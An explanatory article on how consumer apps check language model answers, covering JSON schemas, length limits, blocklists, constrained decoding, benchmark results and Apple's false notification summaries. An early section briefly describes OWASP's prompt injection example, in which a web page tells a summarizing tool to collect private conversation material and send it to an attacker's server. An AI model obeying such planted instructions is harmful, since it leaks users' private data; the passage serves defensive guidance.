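# Checking language model answers in consumer apps with JSON schemas, length limits and blocklists

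## How an app checks a model's answer before showing it

An output check is an automatic test that an app applies to a language model's answer before the user sees it, or while the answer is still appearing on the screen. Consumer apps mostly use simple tests of whether the answer fits a fixed data format, is short enough, and contains no banned words or links. When an answer fails, the app can ask the model again or show a fallback message that the developer wrote in advance. Ordinary code runs these tests almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same text. But the tests cover only an answer's form and wording, so a wrong answer can pass all of them.

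### What the app receives

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many apps send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and returns a response. The sample response in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* contains the text of the answer, a count of the tokens used, and a field named `stop_reason`, which records why the model stopped. It may have finished, reached a token limit or declined to answer.

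The model's answer is a string of characters, even when the developer has asked for JSON, a plain-text format that sets out data as named fields and values so that other programs can read it. The app must parse the string, meaning read it and split it into those fields, before it can show a title or cooking time.

Developers treat the model's answer as untrusted, as they do text a stranger types into a web form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guide from a nonprofit that works on software security, advises developers to "treat the model as any other user". Anyone who can get text into the prompt has some control over the answer. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or file contains text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In OWASP's example, a tool that summarizes websites reads a page containing an instruction to collect private material from the user's conversation.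 Nothing checks the output, so the material is sent to an attacker's server. An answer may also contain program code that the user's browser would run. The usual defense is to encode the answer before display, converting its special characters so that the browser shows them as text instead of executing them.

OWASP's guide is about damage to software and data, and it treats too much trust in a model's accuracy as a separate problem. Google's safety guidance for developers who use its Gemini models focuses more on the person reading the answer. Models produce unexpected text, some of it offensive and some factually wrong, and Google makes developers responsible for dealing with it.

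### A recipe app and its rules

Take an invented app that asks a model for short recipes and shows each one on a card. The card has room for a title, some steps, a time in minutes and a safety warning. The developer writes this down as a schema, a formal description of which fields a piece of JSON must have and what kind of value each may hold:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["title", "steps", "minutes", "warning"],
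  "properties": {
    "title":   { "type": "string" },
    "steps":   { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "minutes": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "warning": { "type": "string" }
  }
}
```

An app can check a model's answer with JSON Schema, the standard language for describing what JSON data must look like. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines most of its keywords. `required` lists the fields that must be present, `type` sets the kind of value (a string is a piece of text, an array is a list), and `minimum` sets the lowest number allowed. An `integer` may be 20 or 20.0, but not 20.5 or "twenty". A newer draft, the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), is a first step toward a formal internet standard and is not yet ready to replace the versions in wide use.

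The developer adds two rules in ordinary code. The first is a length cap, which limits how many tokens, characters or words an answer may have. Here the title, steps and warning together may have up to 300 characters. The second is a blocklist, a list of words, patterns, names or web addresses that an answer may not contain. This one contains *kill*, *bomb*, *naked*, *breast* and *cocaine*, copied from a list made for a chat forum. The app also refuses any answer with a web address, since a recipe card doesn't need one.

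Developers differ over details, but their apps roughly follow the order in *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a chapter of an Aalto University programming course. The app checks whether the request worked, whether the expected fields are there, and whether the content is usable, then decides what to do if a check fails. The recipe app does this in six steps.

1. Read the stop reason, to see whether the model finished.
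2. Parse the text as JSON.
3. Validate the fields against the schema.
4. Count the characters that the user would see.
5. Search the same characters for the five words and for web addresses.
6. Encode the text and display it, or else retry or show the fallback message.

The app has to parse the answer early because the later steps need the result. For example, it can't measure the warning's length until it has separated the warning from the rest of the string.

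The third step can let through a useless answer. A recipe with an empty title, an empty list of steps, a time of one minute and an empty warning is valid against the schema above, because every field is present and every value is of the right type. A developer can add keywords to rule out empty fields, but Wright and colleagues caution that structural validation "may be insufficient" for an app to use some values correctly. For instance, the standard has a keyword for checking that a value has the form of an email or web address, but they do not expect the software to check whether the address exists.

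Some providers can enforce the schema as the model writes, using constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. The app still needs its own tests, because this enforcement may not cover every keyword. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the unsupported ones, including `minimum` and `maxLength`, which limits the characters in a string. The recipe schema as printed would therefore cause an error, and the developer would have to move the test on minutes into the app. The 300-character limit belongs in the app anyway, because it applies to the card's total text and `maxLength` measures only one string at a time.

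All six steps are for apps that wait for the whole answer. Many chat apps instead stream the answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing it, so a check may fail on text the user has already read.

### Three answers

A user asks for tomato soup, and the model returns this:

```text
{"title": "Tomato soup", "steps": ["Fry one onion in butter.",
"Add canned tomatoes and sim
```

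The model has hit its token limit in the middle of a word. The stop reason records this, and parsing fails anyway because the last quotation mark and the closing brackets are missing. Rejecting the answer is right, since the recipe is incomplete and has no time or warning to put on the card. If the model had finished but had given the time as "about twenty", the text would have parsed but failed the schema check, because "about twenty" is not an integer.

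The next user wants something with chicken.

```json
{
  "title": "Lemon chicken breast",
  "steps": [
    "Rub the chicken with oil, salt and lemon.",
    "Bake at 200 °C until the center reaches 74 °C."
  ],
  "minutes": 30,
  "warning": "Wash your hands after touching raw chicken."
}
```

This answer parses, fits the schema and is 150 characters long, but the search finds *breast* in the title and the app withholds a good recipe. A harmless answer that a check blocks is called a false positive. How often this happens depends partly on how the search matches words. If the app looked for the five words as runs of letters anywhere in the text, it would also block every recipe that mentions a skillet, because *skillet* contains *kill*. Matching only whole words would let the skillet recipes through but would still block the chicken breast recipe.

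The third request is for a bean salad.

```json
{
  "title": "Quick red bean salad",
  "steps": [
    "Soak dry red kidney beans overnight, then drain.",
    "Simmer in fresh water for 5 minutes.",
    "Cool and toss with oil, lemon and parsley."
  ],
  "minutes": 10,
  "warning": "None needed."
}
```

The bean salad answer passes every check. The JSON is valid, the four fields hold values of the right type, the text has 158 characters, and none of the five blocked words appears. But dry red kidney beans contain a lectin, a protein that makes people ill unless the beans are cooked thoroughly. The Government of Canada's *Lectins in Dry Legumes* advises soaking the beans for at least five hours, throwing away the water and boiling them vigorously for at least ten minutes. Ohio State University's *Chow Line*, citing US Food and Drug Administration material, says that as few as four or five badly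 cooked beans can cause severe vomiting within hours. The answer is a false negative, a harmful or misleading answer that a check lets through.

The code worked as designed. The schema requires the warning to be a string, and "None needed." is one. Raising the minimum for `minutes` would not help much, because a safe time for beans is far too long for an omelet. The answer does badly on value accuracy, the share of fields whose contents are right. All four fields are well formed, but the steps, the time and the warning are wrong, so value accuracy is one in four. To catch these errors, the app would need something to compare the answer with. A grounding check, for example, tests whether a source document (here, a food-safety page) supports the answer.

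One of the two errors is also easier for the developer to notice. The app logs each blocked chicken recipe as a failed check, so the developer can count these failures and take *breast* off the blocklist. But it logs the bean salad as a success, so the developer may not learn of the problem until someone who ate the salad complains.

### Retrying and falling back

The app's response should depend on why the answer failed. If the token limit cut the answer short, Anthropic advises raising the limit or letting the model continue, which should fix the tomato soup answer. If a filter judges the answer harmful, Google suggests either showing a pre-scripted message or trying again, since the same prompt sometimes produces a different answer. Trying again is unlikely to help with the lemon chicken, because the user asked for chicken breast and the next recipe will very likely contain the word "breast"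 too. Each attempt also uses time and tokens, so a sensible rule for an app of this kind is to retry once and then show the pre-scripted message.

Aalto University's course advises developers to design the fallback before anything goes wrong, because behavior they improvise afterwards tends to be inconsistent. It also warns against "Something went wrong", which doesn't tell the user what to do next. The recipe app might show "We couldn't write this recipe. Try another dish, or browse our tested recipes." That message is polite and offers alternatives, but someone who wanted lemon chicken still can't tell that a single word blocked the recipe, or that asking for chicken thighs would have worked.

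### Three ways to limit length

An app can keep answers short by asking the model for short answers, capping the number of tokens it can generate, or cutting the finished text. These methods affect a sentence differently. Suppose the model is about to write "Do not eat the beans until they have boiled for 10 minutes."

Asking for a short answer in the prompt avoids cutting a sentence off partway. The model may write something shorter, such as "Boil the beans for 10 minutes before eating." It may also exceed the requested length, because the prompt does not enforce it. The 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommended asking for a number of sentences or paragraphs rather than words, on the grounds that models work in tokens and do not count words well.

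A token cap is a hard limit that the provider enforces while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Reducing latency* recommends it as a guard against overlong output. The cap can cut a sentence off partway, as in "Do not eat the beans until they have boi". The 2025 guidance called it a blunt technique, best for multiple-choice or short answers where the important part comes first. If the answer is in JSON, a missing bracket at the end makes the whole answer unreadable, as in the soup example.

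A tight token cap can even leave no room for an answer, because some models write hidden reasoning first and that reasoning also uses tokens. In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described requests in which the reasoning used all the allowed tokens and the app received an empty answer. Anthropic's sample code leaves room under the cap for this reasoning.

The third way is to let the model finish, parse the answer, and then trim the text in the app. This doesn't break the JSON, because the app has already parsed it. The effect on the sentence may be worse than under a token cap, because the damage can be hard to see. A cut after 43 characters leaves "Do not eat the beans until they have boiled", which reads as a complete sentence but omits the ten minutes of boiling. Cutting only at the end of a sentence avoids fragments but still removes the end of the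 text, which on a recipe card is the warning. Anthropic suggests adding a notice to truncated text so that the reader knows something is missing. The recipe app avoids the problem by rejecting any answer over 300 characters and asking for a shorter one instead of trimming it.

### Lists, classifiers and refusals

A blocklist permits everything except what is on it. An allowlist works the other way round: it names the only values or addresses permitted, and the app refuses everything else. JSON Schema has a keyword for this, `enum`, under which a value is valid only if it equals one of the listed options. The recipe developer could write six standard warnings and have the model pick one, which would keep strange or offensive warnings off the card for good. (The model could still pick the wrong one.)

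The blocklist lets through a new insult that its maker did not foresee, and the allowlist rejects a new but valid warning for the same reason. Anthropic notes that its models sometimes return a listed value with different capitalization, so an allowlist check that is case-sensitive will also reject a correct choice.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to judge whether text is harmful, rather than matching listed words. Its output is a degree rather than a yes or no. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes a format in which each category of harm gets a probability from negligible to high and a separate severity rating. A good classifier should recognise lemon chicken breast as food because it can take the surrounding words into account. It would probably pass the bean salad too, since a cooking time is unrelated to the hate speech or sexual content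 it is trained to detect. Google recommends blocklists for "simple situations" and mentions classifiers alongside them. Its cloud service runs both, and reports separately whether an answer stopped because of a blocklisted term, a safety filter or the token limit.

A model can refuse a request before the app runs any of its own checks, which leaves no recipe to test. The app can easily mistake a refusal for a formatting fault, because an apology does not fit a recipe schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* puts the refusal in a separate field, which the app can look for before it validates anything. Anthropic uses the stop reason, but safety classifiers return the value "refusal", so the distinction between a refusal and a classifier's decision is less clear. An app that doesn't check for these signals will log a refusal as malformed JSON and may send the same request again. Anthropic instead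 advises trying a different model, which usually does answer.

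## OpenAI's Structured Outputs and what a valid schema guarantees

Structured Outputs is a feature of OpenAI's programming interface that forces a model's answer to fit a schema the developer supplies. OpenAI released it on August 6, 2024, and Anthropic, Google and others now offer similar features. With it, the invented recipe app wouldn't receive "about twenty" in a field that needs an integer. The guarantee has exceptions and covers only the form of an answer. Several tests from 2026 measured how often well-formed answers are wrong and whether enforcing the form makes answers worse.

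### From asking for JSON to enforcing a schema

Developers first got JSON by asking for it in the prompt. The model usually returned what they asked for, but it might add a sentence before the JSON, leave out a field or put a comma where JSON doesn't allow one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes developers working around these problems with open-source tools, careful prompts and repeated requests.

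In 2023 OpenAI added JSON mode, which makes the model produce valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema. The recipe app could still receive `{"dish": "Tomato soup", "time": "half an hour"}`, which parses without error but has none of the fields that the card needs. OpenAI warns that if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit, so the API returns an error when the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the request. OpenAI still offers the mode, mainly for older models, and recommends schema enforcement wherever a model supports it.

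The 2024 launch post compares three results on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complicated schemas, reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but at 93%, an app that sends a million requests a day would still have 70,000 failures a day.

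Anthropic followed with a public beta for its Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 models, which it announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*. The beta's version label dates from November 2025, and the feature is now generally available. Google calls its version "response schema", and Apple offers a similar feature, guided generation, for its on-device models.

A developer can apply a schema to the answer itself or to a tool call. In a tool call, the model picks a function that the app offers, such as one that creates a calendar event, and fills in its arguments. The app then runs the function, so a wrong value can make it book the wrong meeting as well as display a wrong fact.

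### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks a token. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities before the software picks.

1. Before the model writes anything, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define which strings of characters are valid.
2. At each step, the software compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could come next.
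3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one, and picks a token from them.

The second step has to run again after every token because the permitted set keeps changing. In OpenAI's example, a schema with a single field named `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start of the answer but not once the model has written `{"val`. In the recipe schema, the text after `"minutes":` has to be a number, so the word "about" has a probability of zero there, however high the model's original probability for it was.

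Written as a formula, with p(t) for the model's original probability of token t, and A for the set of tokens that the grammar permits at that point, the new probability p′(t) is:

```text
p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) for every token u in A)    if t is in A
p′(t) = 0                                              if t is not in A
```

Suppose a food app asks a model whether some leftover rice is safe to eat, and the schema's `enum` keyword allows only "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose also that each word is one token and that, without the schema, the model would give "unclear" a probability of 0.70, "safe" 0.20 and "unsafe" 0.10. The schema rules out "unclear", so the other two probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.30, which raises "safe" to 0.67 and "unsafe" to 0.33. If the software always takes the most probable token, the app receives "safe" every time, and the JSON doesn't show that "unclear"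 would have had a probability of 0.70 without the schema.

The developer can fix this by adding "unclear" to the list, which leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Ordinary fields have the same problem. OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required, so the model can't skip one it has no value for. OpenAI also warns that the model may invent values when the user's input is unrelated to the schema. Its guide suggests letting a field hold `null`, JSON's marker for "no value", to imitate an optional field, and telling the model in the prompt what to return when the input doesn't fit.

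Masking one token at a time can also distort the choice between permitted answers. Suppose a schema allows only "safe" and "not safe", and the model's first word is "safe" with probability 0.40 and "not" with probability 0.60. After "not", the next word is "sure" with probability 0.90 and "safe" with probability 0.10. Unconstrained, the model would write "not sure" 54% of the time, "safe" 40% and "not safe" 6%, so "safe" is much more likely than "not safe". But the mask allows "not" because it can begin a valid answer, and then allows only "safe" after it, so the app receives "not safe" 60% of the time. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park and colleagues, 2024), which showed that simple masking can push a model toward answers that are valid but worse in meaning.

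Software tracks the grammar in two main ways. A finite-state machine moves between a fixed number of states and works well for flat schemas, but it can't in general match brackets nested to any depth. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can match them. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has supported the first approach through an add-on called Outlines and the second through one called XGrammar. When vLLM added XGrammar, the time to produce each token under heavy load fell by up to a factor of five.

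Enforcing a schema takes time. At launch, OpenAI needed up to 10 seconds to process a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, then stored the result for later requests. With the open-source tools, Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar and average times of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds for Outlines. An app that uses the same few schemas for all its users will rarely incur this delay. Enforcement also slows the writing of the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested two models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and found that a JSON constraint cut their output per second by 5% to 21%.

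### Exceptions to the guarantee

A model can still refuse a request that includes a schema. Anthropic's API then returns the refusal message even if it doesn't match the schema, reports success (status code 200) and charges for the tokens. The app therefore has to check the stop reason as well as the status code.

The token cap is a second exception, because a grammar doesn't control when the provider stops the model. The tomato soup answer would be cut off with or without enforcement. OpenAI's content filter can also stop an answer partway and leave incomplete JSON. Constrained decoding can itself cause truncation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that failures under JSON mode and Structured Outputs are "rarer but more catastrophic". A model can get stuck in a loop, writing valid text without closing the object. The user may wait a minute for the request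 to hit the cap, and the developer pays for the useless tokens.

Truncation does more harm when an app streams its answers. OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them, and an app can display each one as it arrives. The recipe schema puts `warning` last, so if the answer hits the cap during the steps, the user will already have seen instructions without the warning. Moving `warning` to the top of the schema would avoid this. With Anthropic's models, the developer would also have to keep the field required, because those models write required fields before optional ones.

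The last exception is a schema that the provider won't accept. The request fails with an error before the model writes anything, so a developer will normally find the problem in testing. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. Across all the schemas in a request, Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that can hold more than one type of value. It also rejects schemas whose grammar grows too large, and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Both companies require the line `"additionalProperties": false`, which forbids fields the schema doesn't name. The recipe schema lacks this line, so it would fail at OpenAI too, although OpenAI does support the schema's one-minute minimum.

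Providers also enforce different rules on the contents of a field. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through Bedrock, whose rules closely resemble Anthropic's.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters (`minLength`, `maxLength`) | Not among the supported rules | Not supported | Not supported |
| Text pattern (`pattern`) | Supported | Simple patterns only | Supported, without lookaround or backreferences |
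| Number range (`minimum`, `maximum`) | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Number of items in a list | `minItems` and `maxItems` | `minItems` of 0 or 1 | `minItems` of 0 or 1 |

OpenAI drops the pattern, range and list rules for fine-tuned models, which are models that a developer has trained further on its own examples.

None of the three offers a plain character limit. A developer could imitate one with a pattern such as `^.{0,60}$`, which matches any single line of up to 60 characters, though Anthropic may reject patterns with large ranges. This could be worse than a token cap, because after the sixtieth character the grammar would permit only the closing quotation mark. A longer sentence would be cut off, but the JSON would still be valid and the stop reason would show a normal finish.

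Patterns are also a poor way to enforce a blocklist. They usually forbid a word with a lookahead, a condition on the text that follows, and neither Anthropic nor Bedrock supports lookaheads. The app's own code should therefore search for banned words.

### How often well-formed answers are wrong

OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that a model can still make mistakes inside the fields, such as a wrong step in an equation. Singh and colleagues at the company JigsawStack built a benchmark to measure such mistakes. In each test, a model receives a text, a question and a schema, and must answer in JSON. The benchmark has 5,000 tests based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings. All 21 models received the scans and recordings as text, so the benchmark measures how well they extract facts, not how well they process images or audio. The researchers turned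 off the models' reasoning where they could.

The JSON pass rate is the share of answers that parse and fit the schema. For value accuracy, a field is right only if it exactly matches the correct answer, and any answer that fails the schema scores zero. Across all the tests, every model had a JSON pass rate above 84%, but none had a value accuracy above 80.4%. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 99.3%, and a value accuracy of 79.8%. On the Wikipedia passages, almost all of its answers fit the schema, but fewer than half had every field right.

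The errors are easy to miss. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded the age range as "25 to 35". The value was a string, as the schema required, and it looked reasonable, so only someone who checked the transcript would have noticed the mistake.

Exact matching somewhat understates the models' accuracy. It marks "USA" wrong where the answer key has "United States", and it takes points off a correct list in a different order. A measure that gives credit for shared words raises GPT-5.4's score from 79.8% to 86.9%. The best value accuracy varied with the source, from 83.0% on Wikipedia passages to 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. JigsawStack entered its own model, which came sixth overall, so the company had an interest in the ranking, though less obviously in the gap between fitting the schema and having correct values.

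In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues then repeated the meeting tests on three models with the provider enforcing the schema.

| Model | JSON pass rate, schema in prompt | JSON pass rate, schema enforced | Value accuracy, schema in prompt | Value accuracy, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
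| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Most of the change in value accuracy seems to come from the change in the pass rate. Invalid answers score zero, so dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives a rough accuracy for the valid answers alone. That figure barely changed with enforcement, going from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell, which is strange for a feature meant to guarantee the format. The tests capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and truncation could cause such failures.

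Verma found a similar pattern in tool calls, comparing three models with and without an enforced schema on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public set of requests with known correct calls. Even without the schema, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always produced valid calls, but only 55.5% and 54.5% of their calls matched the expected function and arguments. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

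Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions could handle, so the right response was to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in only 46.0%, although Mistral and Llama had looked almost equal on the first test. For an app that books or buys things, an unwanted call may well be the more expensive mistake, and a schema for the call's arguments doesn't prevent it.

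Chavan's study from September 2026 tested schema enforcement on 14 tasks, using five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware. The models produced valid output on 78.6% to 100% of the tasks without constraints, and all five reached 100% with constraints. Content scores also improved, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rising from 77.1% to 98.6% under XGrammar. On a receipt task, two models had written prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks, or with a dollar sign) instead of as numbers. The grammar allowed only numbers in that field, which raised both models' scores on the task from zero to full marks.

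Constraints did not prevent other errors. One task asked for two calls, a web search and then an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls and got a perfect score, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the email had a body. With only 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's validity by about seven percentage points, so the examples are more informative than the averages.

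Models can fail to produce valid answers when the schema is much larger. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on filling in schemas of 12 to 369 fields from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the answers were valid. No model produced a valid answer on the largest schema, which was for company financial reports. Long output was a large part of the difficulty, since a complete answer for one report ran to about 24,400 tokens.

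Turning on the providers' schema enforcement lowered the overall share of valid answers from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, for example, although 62% of the answers had been valid when the schema was only included in the prompt. Google's documentation, which Ferguson and colleagues quote, warns that its service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. On research papers, however, GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6.2% to 51.0% with enforcement.

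A recipe card with four fields is far below these limits, so the developer of a small consumer app has less reason to worry about ExtractBench's failures than about the wrong values in the other tests. The figures will date quickly, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models than those tested. Some apps reduce the risk of wrong values by having the model select from approved records instead of writing the facts itself.

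### Whether strict formats make answers worse

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, started the debate by reporting that requiring formats such as JSON weakened models' reasoning. The company behind Outlines disputed this, arguing that the researchers had used poorer prompts for the structured answers than for the free-form ones, and that the difference disappeared with better prompts. The disagreement was partly about what to compare, because "requiring JSON" can mean either asking the model for it or enforcing it.

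Verma tested the effects of requesting JSON and of constrained decoding separately. Three models solved 200 school mathematics problems in free text, then with a request for JSON, and then with constrained decoding.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

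Asking for JSON did little harm, and two of the models did better with it. Enforcing JSON lowered Qwen's score by about one point and Llama's by 25. Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its long reasoning used up the token limit before it reached an answer. The format therefore appeared to have a 27-point effect, which disappeared when Verma turned the reasoning off and repeated the test.

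The strongest evidence of harm from enforced schemas comes from very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short puzzles in each of five answer formats. Compared with requesting JSON in the prompt, enforcing a schema with room for only the answer raised valid output from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of answers that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

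The difference is smaller for an app than in these figures, because an app can't use a correct answer in broken JSON. The share of answers that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, and on two-step arithmetic it rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The bigger problem for an app is that failures became harder to detect. Without enforcement, it could catch many bad answers as malformed and retry them, but with enforcement nearly all of them passed the format check.

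In Ray's calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with a prompt to 48.0% with an enforced schema. The JSON was valid every time with both methods, so broken JSON can't explain the drop. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes. Of the 104 wrong entries with the schema, 102 had an error only in the duration. This suggests a bad interaction between this model and the way the software handled that field, more than a general loss of ability. SmolLM2, another model Ray tested, was more accurate with the schema enforced.

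Ray and Chavan got opposite average results with models of similar size, probably because their tasks differed. Many of Chavan's failures were formatting errors, such as prices in quotation marks, which a grammar corrects directly. Ray's puzzles need intermediate steps, and a schema with a single answer field leaves nowhere to write them. In a smaller experiment, Ray let four models solve each problem first and then put the result into JSON. The models got 40.7% right this way, compared with 26.8% when they had to answer directly in the schema and 36.5% when the schema also had a field for an explanation.

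There is little evidence that enforcing a schema makes large hosted models less accurate. In the meeting tests by Singh and colleagues, enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In tests on credit agreements by Ferguson and colleagues, GPT-5's score fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with enforcement, but the newer GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 80.8% to 83.1%. A developer who uses a hosted model and a short schema can probably expect little or no loss of accuracy. A developer who runs a small model on a phone should test the app's own tasks with and without enforcement before choosing.

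Letting a model reason before it fills in the answer seems to prevent much of the drop in answer quality that a schema can cause. In 2024 OpenAI suggested putting a separate reasoning field ahead of the answer in the schema, since a model that fills in the answer field first does so before any reasoning. Anthropic's current models can reason in a separate block, where the grammar doesn't apply, before writing the constrained answer. In its guide, Anthropic now advises against a reasoning field because a schema that asks for step-by-step thinking may trigger a refusal.

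## Apple's notification summaries and length limits

Notification summaries on Apple's phones, tablets and computers use a small language model to condense several notifications into one short line. They are part of Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple began releasing in 2024. In their first months, the summaries attributed false news to the BBC and the New York Times, and Apple turned them off for news apps from January to September 2025. A length limit or a blocklist would not have caught the false summaries. It is less clear whether brevity itself makes a model less accurate, and this seems to depend on the task.

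### How a summary replaces the notifications

When notifications from an app pile up, the phone replaces them with a one-line summary, with semicolons between the stories. Apple presents this as a way to reduce interruptions. The model that writes the summaries runs on the phone. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gives its size as about 3 billion parameters.

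The model writes a new line instead of cutting the old text off partway, so a badly shortened headline still looks complete, unlike truncated JSON. The model also has little to work from. Heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* explains that it shortens an already short notification without opening the app or following the link to the article.

### The false headlines and the suspension

On November 21, 2024, an iPhone combined three New York Times alerts into a summary that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but he had not been arrested. A journalist at ProPublica drew attention to the error on social media. BBC News described a screenshot of the summary in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* but could not verify it independently.

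In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, a summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The summary's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, saying that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

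*BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the BBC's report, also describes a smaller error, a summary that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer". On a single day in January 2025, summaries of BBC alerts said that Luke Littler had won the darts world championship, though the final had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, though the story was about a Brazilian player. According to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*, the BBC demanded an urgent fix, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had already called for Apple to remove the feature.

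Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3. It kept them for other apps, but italicized their text and added a warning that the feature was in beta and could make errors (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025).

News summaries returned with iOS 26, released to the public in September 2025. Users now choose whether to allow them for news and entertainment apps, and a red notice warns that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines" (quoted from Ars Technica in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*). 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* adds that each news summary is labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" and that a one-time prompt lets users keep summarizing an app's alerts or turn the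 summaries off.

The test version still produced some odd results, such as "smell and age intelligence" in a summary of five news items. The public version seems to have done better. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week under iOS 18 but could recall none under iOS 26. A month after the release, the writer had also found no reports of new controversies. This is one person's experience, and many errors go unnoticed because people don't compare summaries with the original alerts.

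Apple released iOS 27 in September 2026. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, credits many of its features to a new generation of Apple's models. Lane (2026) gives the fullest account of what this means for notifications in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, a July post on the blog of Courier, which sells software for sending notifications. Lane reports that the phone now has a core model with about 3 billion parameters and a second with 20 billion, only a small fraction of which are used for each request. News summaries keep their italics and label. In Apple's own tests, people preferred the new on-device model more than twice as often as the previous year's, but a preference test doesn't measure how many summaries are false. Lane adds that Apple has never claimed to have fixed the summaries' accuracy.

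### A false line that passes every check

A length or word check can do little about errors like the Netanyahu summary. Suppose the original alert was "ICC issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu", a headline invented here to match the story.

| Line | Characters | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ICC issues arrest warrant for Netanyahu | 39 | Yes |
| Netanyahu arrest warrant | 24 | Yes |
| Netanyahu arrested | 18 | No |

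Leaving out the word "warrant" shortens the line by six characters and makes it false. The full three-story summary was 100 characters long, and with "arrest warrant" it would have been 106. A 100-character limit would therefore have accepted the false version and rejected the true one.

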